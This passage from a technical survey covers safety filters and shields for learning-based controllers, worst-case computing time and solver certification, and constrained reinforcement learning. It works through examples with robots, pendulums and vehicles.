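Here $\epsilon$ is the allowance for one step's error, and $\rho$, which is below 1, measures how well feedback could bring the system back to a planned path. Each step of correction multiplies the remaining deviation by about $\sqrt{\rho}$.

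The state at step $i+1$ of the old plan becomes step $i$ of the new one, so the formula loosens its limit by $\epsilon_{i+1} - \epsilon_i = \sqrt{\rho}^{\,i}\,\epsilon$. After $i$ steps of correction, a deviation that started at $\epsilon$ has shrunk to the same amount, so the old plan with corrections fits within the new limits. The correcting controller never has to be run or even known, because the proof requires only that it exists.

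In Wabersich and Zeilinger's example, a simulated pendulum had to swing up from hanging to upright without overshooting by more than 5°. They used $\epsilon = 0.02$, $\rho = 0.99$ and $N = 20$. The formula then tightens the limits by 2% after one step, 20% after ten and 38% after twenty. The terminal set consisted of slow movements within 30° of hanging straight down, so with the 38% tightening every plan had to end within about 19°. A longer horizon gives the filter more possible plans but also tightens the limits further. With these settings, a 58-step plan would have no permitted final state.

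The filter also had to plan within regions where its model was reliable. At first it had data only from around the hanging position, but it collected more after each episode. The pendulum reached the upright position after eight episodes without breaking a limit, and the filter intervened less as the model improved. Without the filter, the same learning method broke the limits.

Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that, for any tightening of the limits, the filter can tolerate model error up to some size. If the error stays below that size at all times with probability $p$, and the filter has a solution at the start, the system stays within its limits forever with probability at least $p$. The theorem does not give the size, so they recommend estimating it by simulation, reducing the permitted error until every sampled run satisfies the tightened limits, which means that in practice an important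 number in the guarantee comes from testing.

*Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to models made of several neural networks. When the networks disagree, the model probably lacks data, so the filter plans only where they agree. It also computes a series of ellipsoids that enclose all the states random disturbances could produce, and requires the ellipsoids to stay within the limits. The proof that the ellipsoids are large enough assumes that the model has negligible bias wherever the networks agree. Exploration was much safer than with earlier neural filters, although the tested filter was a simplified version of the one in the proof.

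If an error is larger than the filter allows for, there may be no safe plan. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) adds a second optimisation problem for this case. This problem always has a solution because it penalises violations of the limits instead of forbidding them. Its solutions gradually bring the system back to states where the original filter works.

### What each method accepts

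An optimiser can choose among many escapes, while a simulation tests only one. Suppose the robot is moving at 2 m/s towards a narrow post 1.1 m ahead. It can accelerate at 2 m/s² in any direction and would have to shift 15 cm sideways to clear the post. If it continues for 0.1 s, it will be 0.9 m from the post but need 1.0 m to brake, so a check that simulates only braking rejects the action. But the robot would take another 0.45 s to reach the post, and full sideways acceleration would move it 20 cm in that time. An optimiser can find this swerve, followed by braking on the open floor beyond, and let the robot continue.

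The optimiser also accepts everything that the simulation accepts, provided that both use the same model, horizon, limits and terminal set, because a successful simulation is itself a valid plan. This assumes that the solver finds a plan whenever one exists. According to Schoellig and colleagues, the filter's problem is a quadratic program if the system is linear and flat surfaces bound its permitted sets, but it is generally nonconvex for nonlinear systems. A solver can get stuck on a nonconvex problem and miss a plan. The filter can still follow the rest of its previous plan, so with an accurate model a missed plan makes the system more cautious without making it less safe.

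Safari and Hoagg's method, FlowBarrier, needs only a quadratic program even for many nonlinear systems. It keeps a complete plan in memory and improves it a little at each step. Solving the program gives the current action, the changes to the plan and how much of the horizon to use up. If the plan can't be improved, the system follows it unchanged while the horizon gets shorter, so the program has a solution as long as some horizon remains. Once the horizon runs out, the system is in the terminal set and that set's controller takes over. This shrinking horizon is the continuous-time counterpart of Wabersich and Zeilinger's shortened horizon.

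Safari and Hoagg compared four methods on 100 navigation tasks for a simulated wheeled robot among 46 round obstacles. The robot could brake at 2 m/s², and the terminal set used the same stopping distance, $v^2/4$, as our robot. Each run lasted 20 seconds.

| Method | Reached the goal | Got stuck | Violated safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowBarrier | 88 | 12 | 0 |
| Full predictive controller | 85 | 15 | 0 |
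| Separate planner with backup barrier filter | 44 | 55 | 0 |
| Separate planner with ordinary barrier filter | 37 | 55 | 8 |

All eight violations occurred because the ordinary filter's quadratic program had no solution. The two filters in the lower rows used the same planner, so comparing them gives the best evidence for the value of an escape plan. The backup filter caused no violations and reached seven more goals. The larger gap between these rows and the upper two doesn't show that FlowBarrier is more permissive, because FlowBarrier also planned differently. It took the least computing time of the four. Its guarantee requires exact knowledge of the robot and the obstacles.

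### Results on machines and in simulation

Learned models are often too slow for a filter to evaluate many times at every step. Roullier, Chevet and colleagues had this problem with a 23.2-ton construction machine that has no sensors for its gear or hydraulic pressures (*A Safe and Efficient Control Strategy for a Weakly Instrumented Wheeled Loader*, 2026). They trained a neural network to predict the machine's behaviour, then used it to train a low-level controller that tracks speed commands 100 times a second. With this controller, the machine behaves simply enough for a short formula to describe it. The filter plans with the formula four times a second and keeps a margin for the formula's errors.

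Roullier and colleagues also changed the filter's objective to penalise departures from the route over the whole plan, because a filter that considers only the first action can let the machine drift from its route after an intervention. In simulation, the loader avoided every obstacle and stayed closer to the route than with existing filters. They report that the system ran in real time and kept the physical loader safe under production conditions.

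Planning can be much faster if a learned policy supplies the proposal and the filter only evaluates it. In *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026), each decision for a robot arm took 0.25 to 0.69 ms for horizons of 5 to 60 steps. Unfiltered policies violated constraints in 0.6% to 7.0% of episodes, while the filtered version had no violations in tests under normal conditions. But a strict version of the filter used only 4.4% of the arm policy's proposals, because it also required each one to reduce a planning cost. A more tolerant test raised this to 97.1%, so most of the refusals came from the performance requirement rather than from danger.

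Simulating the fallback can also be more reliable than using a neural network to estimate the state's value. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) compares the two in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks. Agents had no safety violations when the filter simulated its fallback. They had some when it used the learned estimate, though far fewer than agents trained without a filter. Agents with the simulating filter earned at least as much reward as unfiltered agents.

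A filter can also improve performance if the dangerous actions it blocks are bad driving. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) reports that, for a car in an 18-second drift, adding a predictive filter to the learned planner reduced the average heading error by 41.7% and the average distance from the path by 26.0%. The combination needed 3.6 times less computing on average than a full predictive planner.

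Methods that need little computation can also be combined with those that need more. *Shield-Loco* (2026), a filter for walking robots, first simulates the footholds that the robot's planner intends to use. It starts an optimiser only if the simulation predicts a violation. The optimiser tries random alternatives, starting from the original footholds. It weighs safety against the task instead of treating safety as a fixed limit, so the recursive proof doesn't apply.

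The proof doesn't apply to every filter that looks ahead, either. *Energy-Aware Path Following* (2026) presents its filter as a practical aid rather than a safety certificate. The filter simulates several steering commands for a short time and picks the acceptable one closest to the agent's. In ordinary tests it changed almost nothing, with a typical distance from the path of 0.386 m compared with 0.387 m without it. When the vehicle started up to 4.2 m off the path, the filter intervened often but didn't prevent every departure from the permitted corridor, though recovery may have been impossible from some of those starts.

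### Learning the escape

A car can brake hard as its fallback, but a running robot that stops too abruptly falls over. Bastani therefore suggests training the recovery policy with reinforcement learning, starting from states that the agent reaches and rewarding the policy for getting to a resting state. The recovery policy needs no proof of its own, because the check simulates it before relying on it. A poor policy fails more simulations, so the check interrupts the agent more often, but the system stays safe. The black-box version of Simplex by Mehmood and colleagues uses the same principle.

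This reasoning requires a known model without randomness. If outcomes are random, one successful simulation proves little, and the check has to estimate how likely the recovery policy is to fail. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) train a recovery policy to minimise the probability of ever violating the safety requirement. At step $t$, their shield permits the agent's action if the risk of taking it and then switching to the recovery policy is below a threshold $\epsilon_t$. Otherwise, the recovery policy chooses the action.

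An earlier method, Recovery RL, instead estimates the risk if the agent stays in control under the shield. A reckless agent can then make a recoverable action look dangerous, so the shield may block too many actions. RECREG also assigns blocked actions a value of zero during the agent's learning, which discourages it from proposing them again.

Goodall and Belardinelli's main safety theorem has two conditions. The thresholds for all steps must add up to no more than the overall risk limit, and the recovery policy on its own must be within that limit from the start. Under these conditions, according to the theorem, the shielded system is within the limit whatever the agent does. The conditions do not seem sufficient. Suppose a robot has a risk limit of 10% over two steps, with a threshold of 5% for each. The first step has an unavoidable 9% risk of a crash. At the second, the robot can take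 a safe detour or a shortcut with a 4% risk. The recovery policy would take the detour, so its total risk is 9% and both conditions hold. But the shield also permits the shortcut, which raises the total risk to 0.09 + 0.91 × 0.04, or about 12.6%.

A looser bound does hold on the probability of failure, which is at most the recovery policy's initial risk plus the sum of the thresholds. The system therefore stays within the limit if this total is no more than the limit. If the shield accepted none of the agent's actions before a failure, the recovery policy was in control throughout, and the probability of such a failure is at most that policy's initial risk. In all other failures, the recovery policy was in control after the last accepted action, and the probability of these failures together is at most the sum of the thresholds.

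The guarantee is harder to obtain when the shield has to learn the probabilities. Goodall and Belardinelli assume that any excessive risk shows up within some horizon of $H$ steps. They then require the agent to have tried every action in every state a number of times proportional to

$$\left(\frac{H}{\epsilon'}\right)^2 |S| \,\log\frac{|A|\,|S|}{\delta},$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, $\epsilon'$ is the permitted error in the risk, and $\delta$ is the permitted probability that the estimates are wrong. For the slippery-floor robot, with 40 states and three actions, take a horizon of 10 steps and set both $\epsilon'$ and $\delta$ to 1%. Leaving out the constant factor, this comes to almost 400 million attempts at each action in each state. The agent would have to make many of the mistakes that the shield is supposed to prevent before the guarantee applied.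 Another version of RECREG learns the risks directly, without a model, but its proof covers only what the estimates converge to in the long run.

In four small environments where the shield had the exact probabilities, RECREG earned more reward than the risk-budget method of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, in which agents also have to learn how to divide up their risk. In one environment, RECREG scored 26.3 and the risk-budget method scored 19.0. RECREG met the safety target in three of the four environments. In the fourth, 95.1% of runs were safe against a target of 96%, a shortfall about as large as the reported uncertainty.

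## Worst-case computing time and missed deadlines

The safety proofs so far assume that the check finishes before the system has to act. Average speeds, such as the queries per second measured for shields, can't show that it does. Suppose a check takes 1 ms on 999 of every 1,000 decisions and 200 ms on the remaining one. Its average is 1.2 ms, far less than the 100 ms between one robot's decisions. But this robot makes 1,000 decisions in 100 seconds, so about once every 100 seconds a result arrives 100 ms late.

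The safety check may take longer in dangerous situations. An optimiser can often confirm the agent's proposed action at once when the agent is far from any obstacle, but when the agent is close to several limits, the optimiser has to work out which of them restrict the action, and that takes more steps.

Engineers therefore design for the worst-case execution time, the longest a computation can take on given hardware over all permitted inputs. It has to fit within the deadline, the latest moment at which the system can still use the answer. They call the variation in timing from one decision to the next jitter. Wu and Braatz (2023), in *A direct optimization algorithm for input-constrained MPC*, object that most papers on fast optimisers report average times, although the worst case determines how often a controller can run. (MPC stands for model predictive control, the planning method behind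 predictive safety filters.)

### What a late verdict costs

At 2 m/s, a robot travels 0.1 m during a 0.05 s delay in a check, so it needs that much more distance to stop safely. The monitor in the first section let the robot keep its speed for another 0.1 s if at least 1.2 m remained, assuming the check took no time. Suppose the check passes at 1.25 m. At the next reading, 1.05 m remain and the check fails, but it takes 0.05 s to finish, and by then the robot is 0.95 m from the wall. The robot needs 1.0 m to stop, so it hits the wall at about 0.45 m/s. Raising the required distance from 1.2 m to 1.3 m prevents this.

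*Compute-Constrained Safety Filters with Neuromorphic Event Triggering* (2026) makes a similar correction for barrier functions in general. Its filter needs up to $T$ seconds to find an action, so the method tightens the barrier condition to ensure that the action is safe in the state the system will have reached by then. It also starts each computation early enough that the previous action keeps the system safe in the meantime. Every new action is applied exactly $T$ seconds after its computation began, even if the result was ready sooner, so variation in computing time doesn't affect when the machine receives it.

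### Why testing doesn't find the maximum

This correction works only if $T$ is an upper limit, and timing the program many times doesn't establish one. In their survey *The Worst-Case Execution Time Problem*, Wilhelm, Engblom and colleagues explain that the slowest run in a test is generally faster than the slowest possible run, because nobody knows which input is the worst. Measurement was still the usual method in most of industry when they wrote.

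The alternative is to analyse the program without running it. No method can find the worst-case time of every program, because it would also have to determine whether the program ever stops, which is impossible in general. Programmers of real-time systems therefore give every loop a maximum number of repetitions. The analysis can then look for the slowest path through the program and add up the time its instructions take.

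Adding up instruction times is harder on modern processors. The time for one instruction can vary by several orders of magnitude, depending partly on whether its data are already in the cache, a small and fast memory. Even assuming the slowest case for every instruction can underestimate a program's worst-case time. On one Motorola processor, a cache miss could make a whole program faster, because it stopped the processor from loading instructions that it would later have discarded.

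### Preparation cost and cost per decision

Designers can often have computations done before the system runs, when deadlines hardly matter, rather than at the moment of decision. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes this choice for the switch in a Simplex architecture. If designers compute the set of recoverable states in advance, even a small processor can check it, but the system has to be more cautious. Computing the set during operation allows less caution but takes more time. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) presents an autonomous car that does its computation during operation. The car repeatedly computes where it and its opponents could be in the near future, and switches to a safety controller if these areas overlap or contain an obstacle.

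The table compares the main kinds of check. Here $n$ is the number of state variables, $m$ the number of action components, $c$ the number of constraints and $N$ the number of steps in a plan.

| Check | Preparation | Work per decision | Time limit known in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table lookup | Grows with the number of states, so exponentially with $n$ | One lookup, almost regardless of the number of states | Yes |
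| Closed-form correction | Finding a barrier function | About $nm$ operations for the coefficients, then proportional to $m$; one constraint only | Yes |
| Fallback simulation | Choosing a fallback and its resting states | $N$ model steps, with up to $c$ constraints to test after each | Yes, if one model step has a limit |
| Quadratic program for one action | Finding one or more barrier functions | Cost per iteration grows with $m$ and $c$; the number of iterations can grow exponentially with $c$ | Only with a certificate |
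| Optimisation over the full horizon | Building a model and a terminal set | About $N(n+m)^3$ operations per iteration | With a certificate if the model is linear, usually not otherwise |

The rate in the last row comes from *Real-Time Input-Constrained MPC Using Fast Gradient Methods*, by Richter, Jones and Morari, and applies to an interior-point solver adapted to the structure of a linear planning problem. Doubling the horizon doubles the work per iteration, while doubling both $n$ and $m$ multiplies it by eight.

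Designers can guarantee a maximum computing time for a quadratic program by solving it in advance for every input, as Wabersich and colleagues did for their electric motor. The filter took 14.5 to 23.7 microseconds on average, depending on its tuning, and even the calculated maximum left most of the 150 microseconds between samples free for other tasks. For their chain of five pendulums, they solved the program online, which took 3.4 ms on average, with a standard deviation of 1.7 ms. The average is far below the 100 ms between decisions, but it doesn't establish a maximum. Solving in advance is often not possible for larger problems because, as Richter and colleagues note, the number of regions to store can grow exponentially.

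### Why a usually fast solver can be very slow

Many solvers for quadratic programs use an active-set method. At the best permitted action, some constraints have no room to spare, and these are the active ones. A solver that knew which they were could find the action from one system of linear equations. Since it doesn't, it starts with a guess, the working set, and corrects it one constraint at a time:

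1. It solves the equations for the current working set.
2. If the result breaks a constraint, the solver moves towards it until it meets the first constraint in the way, adds that constraint to the working set and returns to step 1.
3. If the result breaks no constraint, the solver checks whether dropping one from the working set would allow a better action. If so, it drops one and returns to step 1. Otherwise it has finished.

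With $c$ constraints there are $2^c$ possible working sets, which is 4,096 for 12 constraints and about a trillion for 40. Nothing in the method prevents a solver from visiting a large share of them. The mathematicians Victor Klee and George Minty constructed a problem in which the permitted region is a distorted cube in $k$ dimensions, and the simplex method, an active-set method for linear problems, visits all $2^k$ corners before it finishes. (It has nothing to do with the Simplex architecture.)

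Such problems are contrived. In an ordinary control problem, few constraints are close to active at any moment, and the working set from the previous decision is often almost right for the next one. Arnström and Axehill (2020), in *A Unifying Complexity Certification Framework for Active-Set Methods for Convex Quadratic Programming*, report that the computation required in practice often grows only polynomially.

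### Certifying an iteration limit

To set a deadline, designers need the maximum for their own problem. Arnström and Axehill compute it before the system runs, by following the solver through all possible inputs at once:

1. Their program begins with the whole range of inputs, such as states and target values, as a single region with the solver's initial working set.
2. It determines which constraint the solver would add or drop next for each input in the region. For a given working set, the solution of the equations is a linear function of the input plus a constant, so the boundaries between the cases are usually flat.
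3. It splits the region along these boundaries. Each part gets its own working set and its own count of iterations.
4. It continues until the solver has finished in every region. The highest count is the maximum.

For example, suppose a solver has to find the acceleration between −2 and 1 m/s² that is closest to the agent's proposal. It starts at zero with an empty working set. If the proposal is within the limits, the solver finishes in one iteration. If the proposal is too high or too low, the solver stops at the limit, adds that limit to the working set and confirms the answer in a second iteration. These three cases cover every possible proposal, so the solver never needs more than two iterations.

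Arnström and Axehill tested the method on standard control problems. For comparison, they solved each problem repeatedly with randomly chosen inputs, for as long as its certification had taken.

| Problem | Constraints | Certified maximum | Most iterations in random tests | Certification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0.13 s |
| Inverted pendulum | 10 | 19 | 19 | 15 s |
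| DC motor | 10 | 14 | 10 | 46 s |
| Process with several inputs and outputs | 12 | 14 | 12 | 56 s |
| F-16 aircraft | 12 | 21 | 14 | 541 s |

For the F-16, the certification divided the inputs into 41,971 regions and found that the solver needs at most 21 iterations. The solver never took more than 14 in random tests, so a designer who relied on them would have allowed a third less time than the worst case requires. Where the two figures differed, Arnström and Axehill ran the solver on an input from the worst region and confirmed the certified number.

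The certificate assumes exact arithmetic. According to *Lift, Partition, and Project* (2022), rounding errors can make an active-set solver cycle through the same working sets forever, even if its certificate gives a finite maximum. The paper extends the certification to cover these errors. A certificate also applies to only one fixed model, so a filter that updates its model at every step would need a new certificate each time.

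Wu and Braatz avoid the second problem with an interior-point solver whose number of iterations depends only on the number of variables $k$ and the required accuracy $\epsilon$:

$$\left\lceil \frac{\ln(2k/\epsilon)}{2\ln\bigl(1+(\sqrt{2}-1)/\sqrt{2k}\bigr)} \right\rceil + 1.$$

With $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$, the predicted number of iterations is 96 for 10 variables and 202 for 40. In simulations of an unstable F-16 model, the solver took exactly the predicted number. At a billion operations per second, 202 iterations take 5.9 ms, well within the 50 ms between decisions. Common interior-point solvers are often faster, needing fewer than 50 iterations, but have no comparable guarantee.

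The solver and the certified gradient method of Richter and colleagues handle only limits on actions. A safety filter also needs limits on states, such as the position of the wall. Wu and Braatz have extended their approach to state limits by penalising violations, but a filter built this way would need penalties high enough that breaking a limit never gives a net benefit.

The certificates by Wu and Braatz and by Arnström and Axehill give counts of operations or iterations. Converting these counts into seconds usually means assuming that the processor works at a constant rate. Caches can make that rate vary, so designers still have to analyse the program's timing on their actual hardware.

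### What to do when time runs out

Even a certified solver can miss its deadline if another program delays it. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that control machines, mentions reserved memory bandwidth and separate real-time controllers as ways to isolate critical software. The system also needs a timer that runs independently of the check and a rule for what happens when the timer expires.

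A check that simulates a fixed fallback can treat a time-out as a refusal and switch to the fallback. Every approved action leaves the system in a state from which the fallback works, so the guarantee still holds if the check has allowed for the time until the switch. The fallback must be ready without a long computation.

A predictive filter can't always do the same. For example, the robot that planned to swerve around a narrow post was already too close to stop, so braking after a time-out would make it hit the post. It has to follow the rest of its last safe plan instead. If the model is exact, this keeps the guarantee through any number of time-outs, just as it does when the filter finds no new plan.

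Time-outs are more dangerous when the model is inexact. The tightened limits of Wabersich and Zeilinger leave room for a corrected version of the old plan, but finding that version requires the computation that has just timed out. If the system follows the old plan without correction, its errors can build up from step to step. To keep the guarantee, the designers need wider margins or a feedback controller that holds the system close to the plan. *Physical AI* limits its claim about using the remaining plan to exact models, and notes that the guarantees of predictive filters don't cover arbitrary solver failures.

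As *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* (2025) explains, a system using the gatekeeper method is always committed to one complete, safe plan, which follows the intended route for a while and then switches to a backup. At each step, the method looks for a better plan and keeps the old one if it finds none, so a time-out needs no special treatment. In the version that *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) reviews, gatekeeper chooses the latest switching time it can certify as safe. For example, a robot 2 m from the wall at 2 m/s can continue for 0.5 s before it must brake. The next computation has up to 0.5 s to finish, even if the robot normally updates its plan every 0.1 s.

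A filter can also use an unfinished solution that already satisfies every constraint. The safety proof requires only a permitted action, not the best one, so stopping early reduces only performance. The active-set method described above starts from a permitted point and never breaks a constraint, so it can stop at any iteration. If the model is exact, the filter can start from the rest of the last safe plan, which gives it a permitted solution before the first iteration. Other solvers may satisfy all the constraints only when they finish, and stopping those early loses the guarantee.

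Executing the agent's proposal unchecked also loses the guarantee. Repeating the previous action loses it too, unless the check approved that action for the longer period.

### Cheap tests before expensive ones

Most decisions are easy, so a system can run a fast test first and use a slower check only if the fast test can't approve the action. A robot might approve any action if the nearest obstacle is more than 5 m away, and otherwise run a simulation or an optimisation. The combination keeps the guarantee if the fast test never approves an unsafe action. The fast test may fail to approve some safe actions, because the slower check will handle them.

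Let the cheap test take time $c_1$ and the expensive one $c_2$, and let $q$ be the share of decisions that need both. Then

$$\text{average time} = c_1 + q\,c_2, \qquad \text{worst-case time} = c_1 + c_2.$$

If the cheap check takes 0.01 ms, the expensive one always takes 20 ms, and 5% of decisions need both, the average is 1.01 ms, compared with 20 ms for the expensive check alone. The worst case rises slightly, to 20.01 ms. Staging therefore saves energy and leaves the processor free for other work most of the time, but it doesn't allow a shorter deadline. The share $q$ of decisions that need both checks depends on the surroundings. In a crowded room, every decision may need the expensive check, and the average then equals the worst case.

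A time limit on the slow check reduces the maximum computing time. If the system stops the check after 5 ms and executes a safe fallback, the worst case is 5.01 ms plus the time to switch, but the system makes more unnecessary interventions.

A fast check can also cover the time between a slow check's results. *Distributionally Robust Safe Motion Planning with Contextual Information* (2025) suggests this for a planner that takes too long to run at every step. The planner would run at longer intervals, and a barrier filter that could run about every 10 microseconds would prevent collisions between updates.

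### Calling the shield only where the agent might fail

In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) use a staged check whose quick test comes from an analysis of the agent itself. They trained more than 250 agents on each of two simulated navigation tasks and selected the five best for each. In the simpler task, Particle World, none of the five collided in 100 trials, but a formal verification tool found inputs for which each would choose an unsafe action. A conventional shield prevented all collisions. It changed only 5% to 11% of actions but had to check every one, which made an episode 31 to 40 times slower to compute.

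Their method finds out in advance where the shield is unnecessary:

1. A sampling program divides the possible inputs into regions where the agent seems safe and regions where it could fail.
2. A formal verifier tries to prove that the agent is safe in each region that seems safe. If it finds a counterexample, it reclassifies the region as unsafe.
3. Another program merges the unsafe regions into fewer, larger ones, because Particle World alone had about 60,000 and searching through them all would take too long. The merged regions may include some safe inputs, which leads only to unnecessary calls to the shield.
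4. During operation, the system calls the shield only if the current input lies in one of the merged regions.

The table gives the range across the five agents in each task. Computing times are multiples of the time for an episode without a shield.

| Task | Time with full shield | Time with guided shield | Decisions that needed the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle World | 31.1 to 40.0 | 13.1 to 21.5 | 28.6% to 44.5% |
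| Mapless Navigation | 4.4 to 4.8 | 1.5 to 3.6 | 1.3% to 61.7% |

The formula for the average roughly fits these results. For one agent in Particle World, the full shield raised the time from 1 to 40, an increase of 39. Calling the shield for 28.6% of decisions should give a time of 1 + 0.286 × 39, or about 12.2, and the measured time was 14.1. Searching the list of regions probably accounts for much of the difference, though the episodes may also have differed in length.

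The worst-case computing time doesn't improve, because when an input lies in an unsafe region, the system has to search the list and then run the full shield. The formal guarantee also covers only Particle World. In Mapless Navigation, Corsi and colleagues skipped the formal verifier to save time, so the agents there are only probably safe in the regions without a shield.

This method depends on the agent's policy, unlike an ordinary shield. The verifier's proofs hold for one fixed neural network, and producing them took about two hours per agent in Particle World. Any further learning would invalidate the proofs, so the method suits agents that have finished training.

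## Constrained training compared with runtime checks

The checks described so far act on an agent's proposed actions without changing its policy. The main alternative is to build the safety limit into training so that the trained policy respects it. Such an agent needs no monitor or fallback and only has to evaluate its policy at each decision.

### A budget for expected cost

The simplest method subtracts a penalty from the reward for each violation, but the result depends heavily on the size of the penalty. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower zone. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot ignored the zone and accumulated a very large number of violations, while with a weight of 5 it never learned to earn any reward.

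A constrained MDP keeps cost and reward separate. Each step has a cost, for example 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere, and the designers set a budget $d$ for the total. The task is to find the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\text{maximise } J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \leq d,$$

where $J$ is the expected total reward and $J_C$ the expected total cost. If the model is small and fully known, a linear program can solve this exactly. Agents with neural networks need approximate methods.

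The most common are Lagrangian methods, which use a penalty that adjusts itself. They combine the two totals into one function:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\pi) - d\bigr).$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ is the price of one unit of cost. The algorithm first changes the policy to increase $L$, then updates the price:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\bigr).$$

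The price rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under. The step size $\alpha$ sets how quickly.

Suppose a robot chooses between a shortcut and a detour on each trip. The shortcut earns 10 on average and has a 10% chance of a crash, while the detour earns 6 and has none. A crash costs 1, and the budget is 0.05 per trip. If the robot takes the shortcut with probability $p$, its expected reward is $6 + 4p$ and its expected cost is $0.1p$, so the best permitted policy has $p = 0.5$. Training has reached $p = 0.8$ and $\lambda = 30$. One update then works like this:

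1. Raising $p$ changes $L$ at a rate of $4 - 0.1\lambda = 1$. With a step size of 0.05, $p$ increases to 0.85.
2. The expected cost is now 0.085, which is 0.035 over budget. With $\alpha = 100$, $\lambda$ increases to 33.5.

The update made the robot less safe because the penalty $\lambda$ was still too low. The robot starts to favour the detour only when $\lambda$ passes 40. If training continues with the same step sizes, $p$ climbs to about 0.90 and doesn't drop below 0.5 until the eleventh update. By then $\lambda$ is close to 58, so the robot becomes too cautious until $\lambda$ comes down again.

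Achiam and colleagues saw a similar delay in their experiments. The four-legged robot roughly kept to its budget for about 350 updates. Then it learned to run, and its costs rose faster than the multiplier increased.

### Constrained policy optimisation

Achiam and colleagues wanted every policy during training to meet the budget, and not just the last one. Their algorithm, constrained policy optimisation (CPO), computes a new multiplier from scratch at each update. Starting from the current policy $\pi_k$, it looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

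$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}[A(s,a)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[A_C(s,a)]}{1-\gamma} \leq d, \qquad D(\pi, \pi_k) \leq \delta.$$

The advantage $A(s,a)$ is how much more reward action $a$ leads to than $\pi_k$ would earn on average from state $s$, and $A_C$ is the same for cost. The discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, gives later steps less weight. $D$, the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two policies, measures how much their action probabilities differ, so the last condition keeps each update small.

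Approximations enter in four places:

1. The averages use the states that the old policy visited, although the new policy will visit others. As *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) explains, the resulting estimates match the true totals in value and slope at the old policy, which makes them reliable only close to it.
2. Even an exact solution can therefore exceed the budget, by up to $\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$. Here $\epsilon$ is the largest expected cost advantage, positive or negative, that the new policy has in any state. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\delta = 0.01$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, this comes to 140. If no step costs more than 1, the discounted total can't exceed 100 anyway, so with these values the bound rules out nothing.
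3. For a neural network, the program replaces reward and cost by linear functions of the network's parameters, and $D$ by a quadratic one. It estimates all of them from sampled episodes.
4. The program then shortens the step until the sampled estimates satisfy the conditions. If the policy is so far over budget that no permitted step would fix it, the program ignores reward for that update and only reduces cost.

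Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that would guarantee the agent stays within the budget, but its steps are too small to be practical. Instead they add a safety margin by counting a learned estimate of the agent's chance of soon entering an unsafe state against the budget. In their simulations, CPO quickly settled near the budget and stayed there, while the Lagrangian method often overshot or undershot it.

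### What an average leaves open

A policy can be dangerous even if it meets its cost budget exactly. A policy that incurs a cost of 100 in one episode out of 100, and none in the others, meets an average budget of 1 per episode, as does a policy that incurs a cost of 1 in every episode. If any cost counts as a failure, the first policy fails in 1% of episodes and the second in all of them.

There is nevertheless a link between expected cost and the probability of failure. Let $N$ be the number of unsafe steps in an episode. An episode with a failure has at least one such step, so

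$$\Pr(\text{failure}) = \Pr(N \geq 1) \leq \mathbb{E}[N].$$

A budget of 0.01 unsafe steps per episode therefore guarantees a failure probability of at most 1%. But it also excludes the policy that fails in 1% of episodes and then spends 100 steps in unsafe states, because its expected cost is 100 times the budget. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, show how much reward this strictness can cost. For a risk limit $\delta$ and an episode with steps 0 to $T$,

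$$R_{\text{cost}} \leq R_{\text{prob}} \leq R_{\text{cost}} + \lambda\,\delta\,\frac{T}{T+1}.$$

$R_{\text{cost}}$ is the best reward under the strict cost budget, $R_{\text{prob}}$ is the best reward under a direct limit on the probability of failure, and $\lambda$ is the multiplier at the solution of the cost-budget problem. The gap between the two rewards is small if the risk limit is low and the budget is easy to meet.

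Designers can also remove the gap by ending the episode at the first failure. $N$ is then either 0 or 1, so its expected value equals the probability of failure. The two are no longer equal if failures are discounted, because with $\gamma = 0.99$ a crash at step 200 adds only 0.13 to the count instead of 1.

Chen and colleagues instead train directly on the probability that a whole episode is safe. In one test, a simulated lunar lander had to keep its speed below a limit throughout the descent with 95% probability. It stayed below the limit in 84.3% of landings when trained with no constraint, 89.0% with a cumulative constraint, and 93.3% and 95.3% with two versions of their method. The cumulative method seems to have used 95% as its target for the share of safe steps, which is looser than the inequality requires, so the comparison doesn't isolate the type of constraint. On a simulated driving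 task, the direct method was safer than a cumulative constraint (99.1% against 89.4%) and earned almost twice the reward.

A convergence proof for constrained training shows that the safety limit holds on average over the policies produced during training, so some of those policies may break it.

### How the two approaches differ

| | Constrained training | Runtime check |
|---|---|---|
| When computation is needed | During training | In advance, at each decision, or both |
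| What designers must have | A signal that measures cost | A model of everything that affects safety, or a reliable fallback and a way to predict where it leads |
| Violations during learning | Usually part of learning | None if the check's premises hold |
| Why reward is lost | Cautious budgets, badly tuned multipliers | Refusals of safe actions |
| What a changed environment requires | More training | A new model or bound estimate, but the agent can stay the same |

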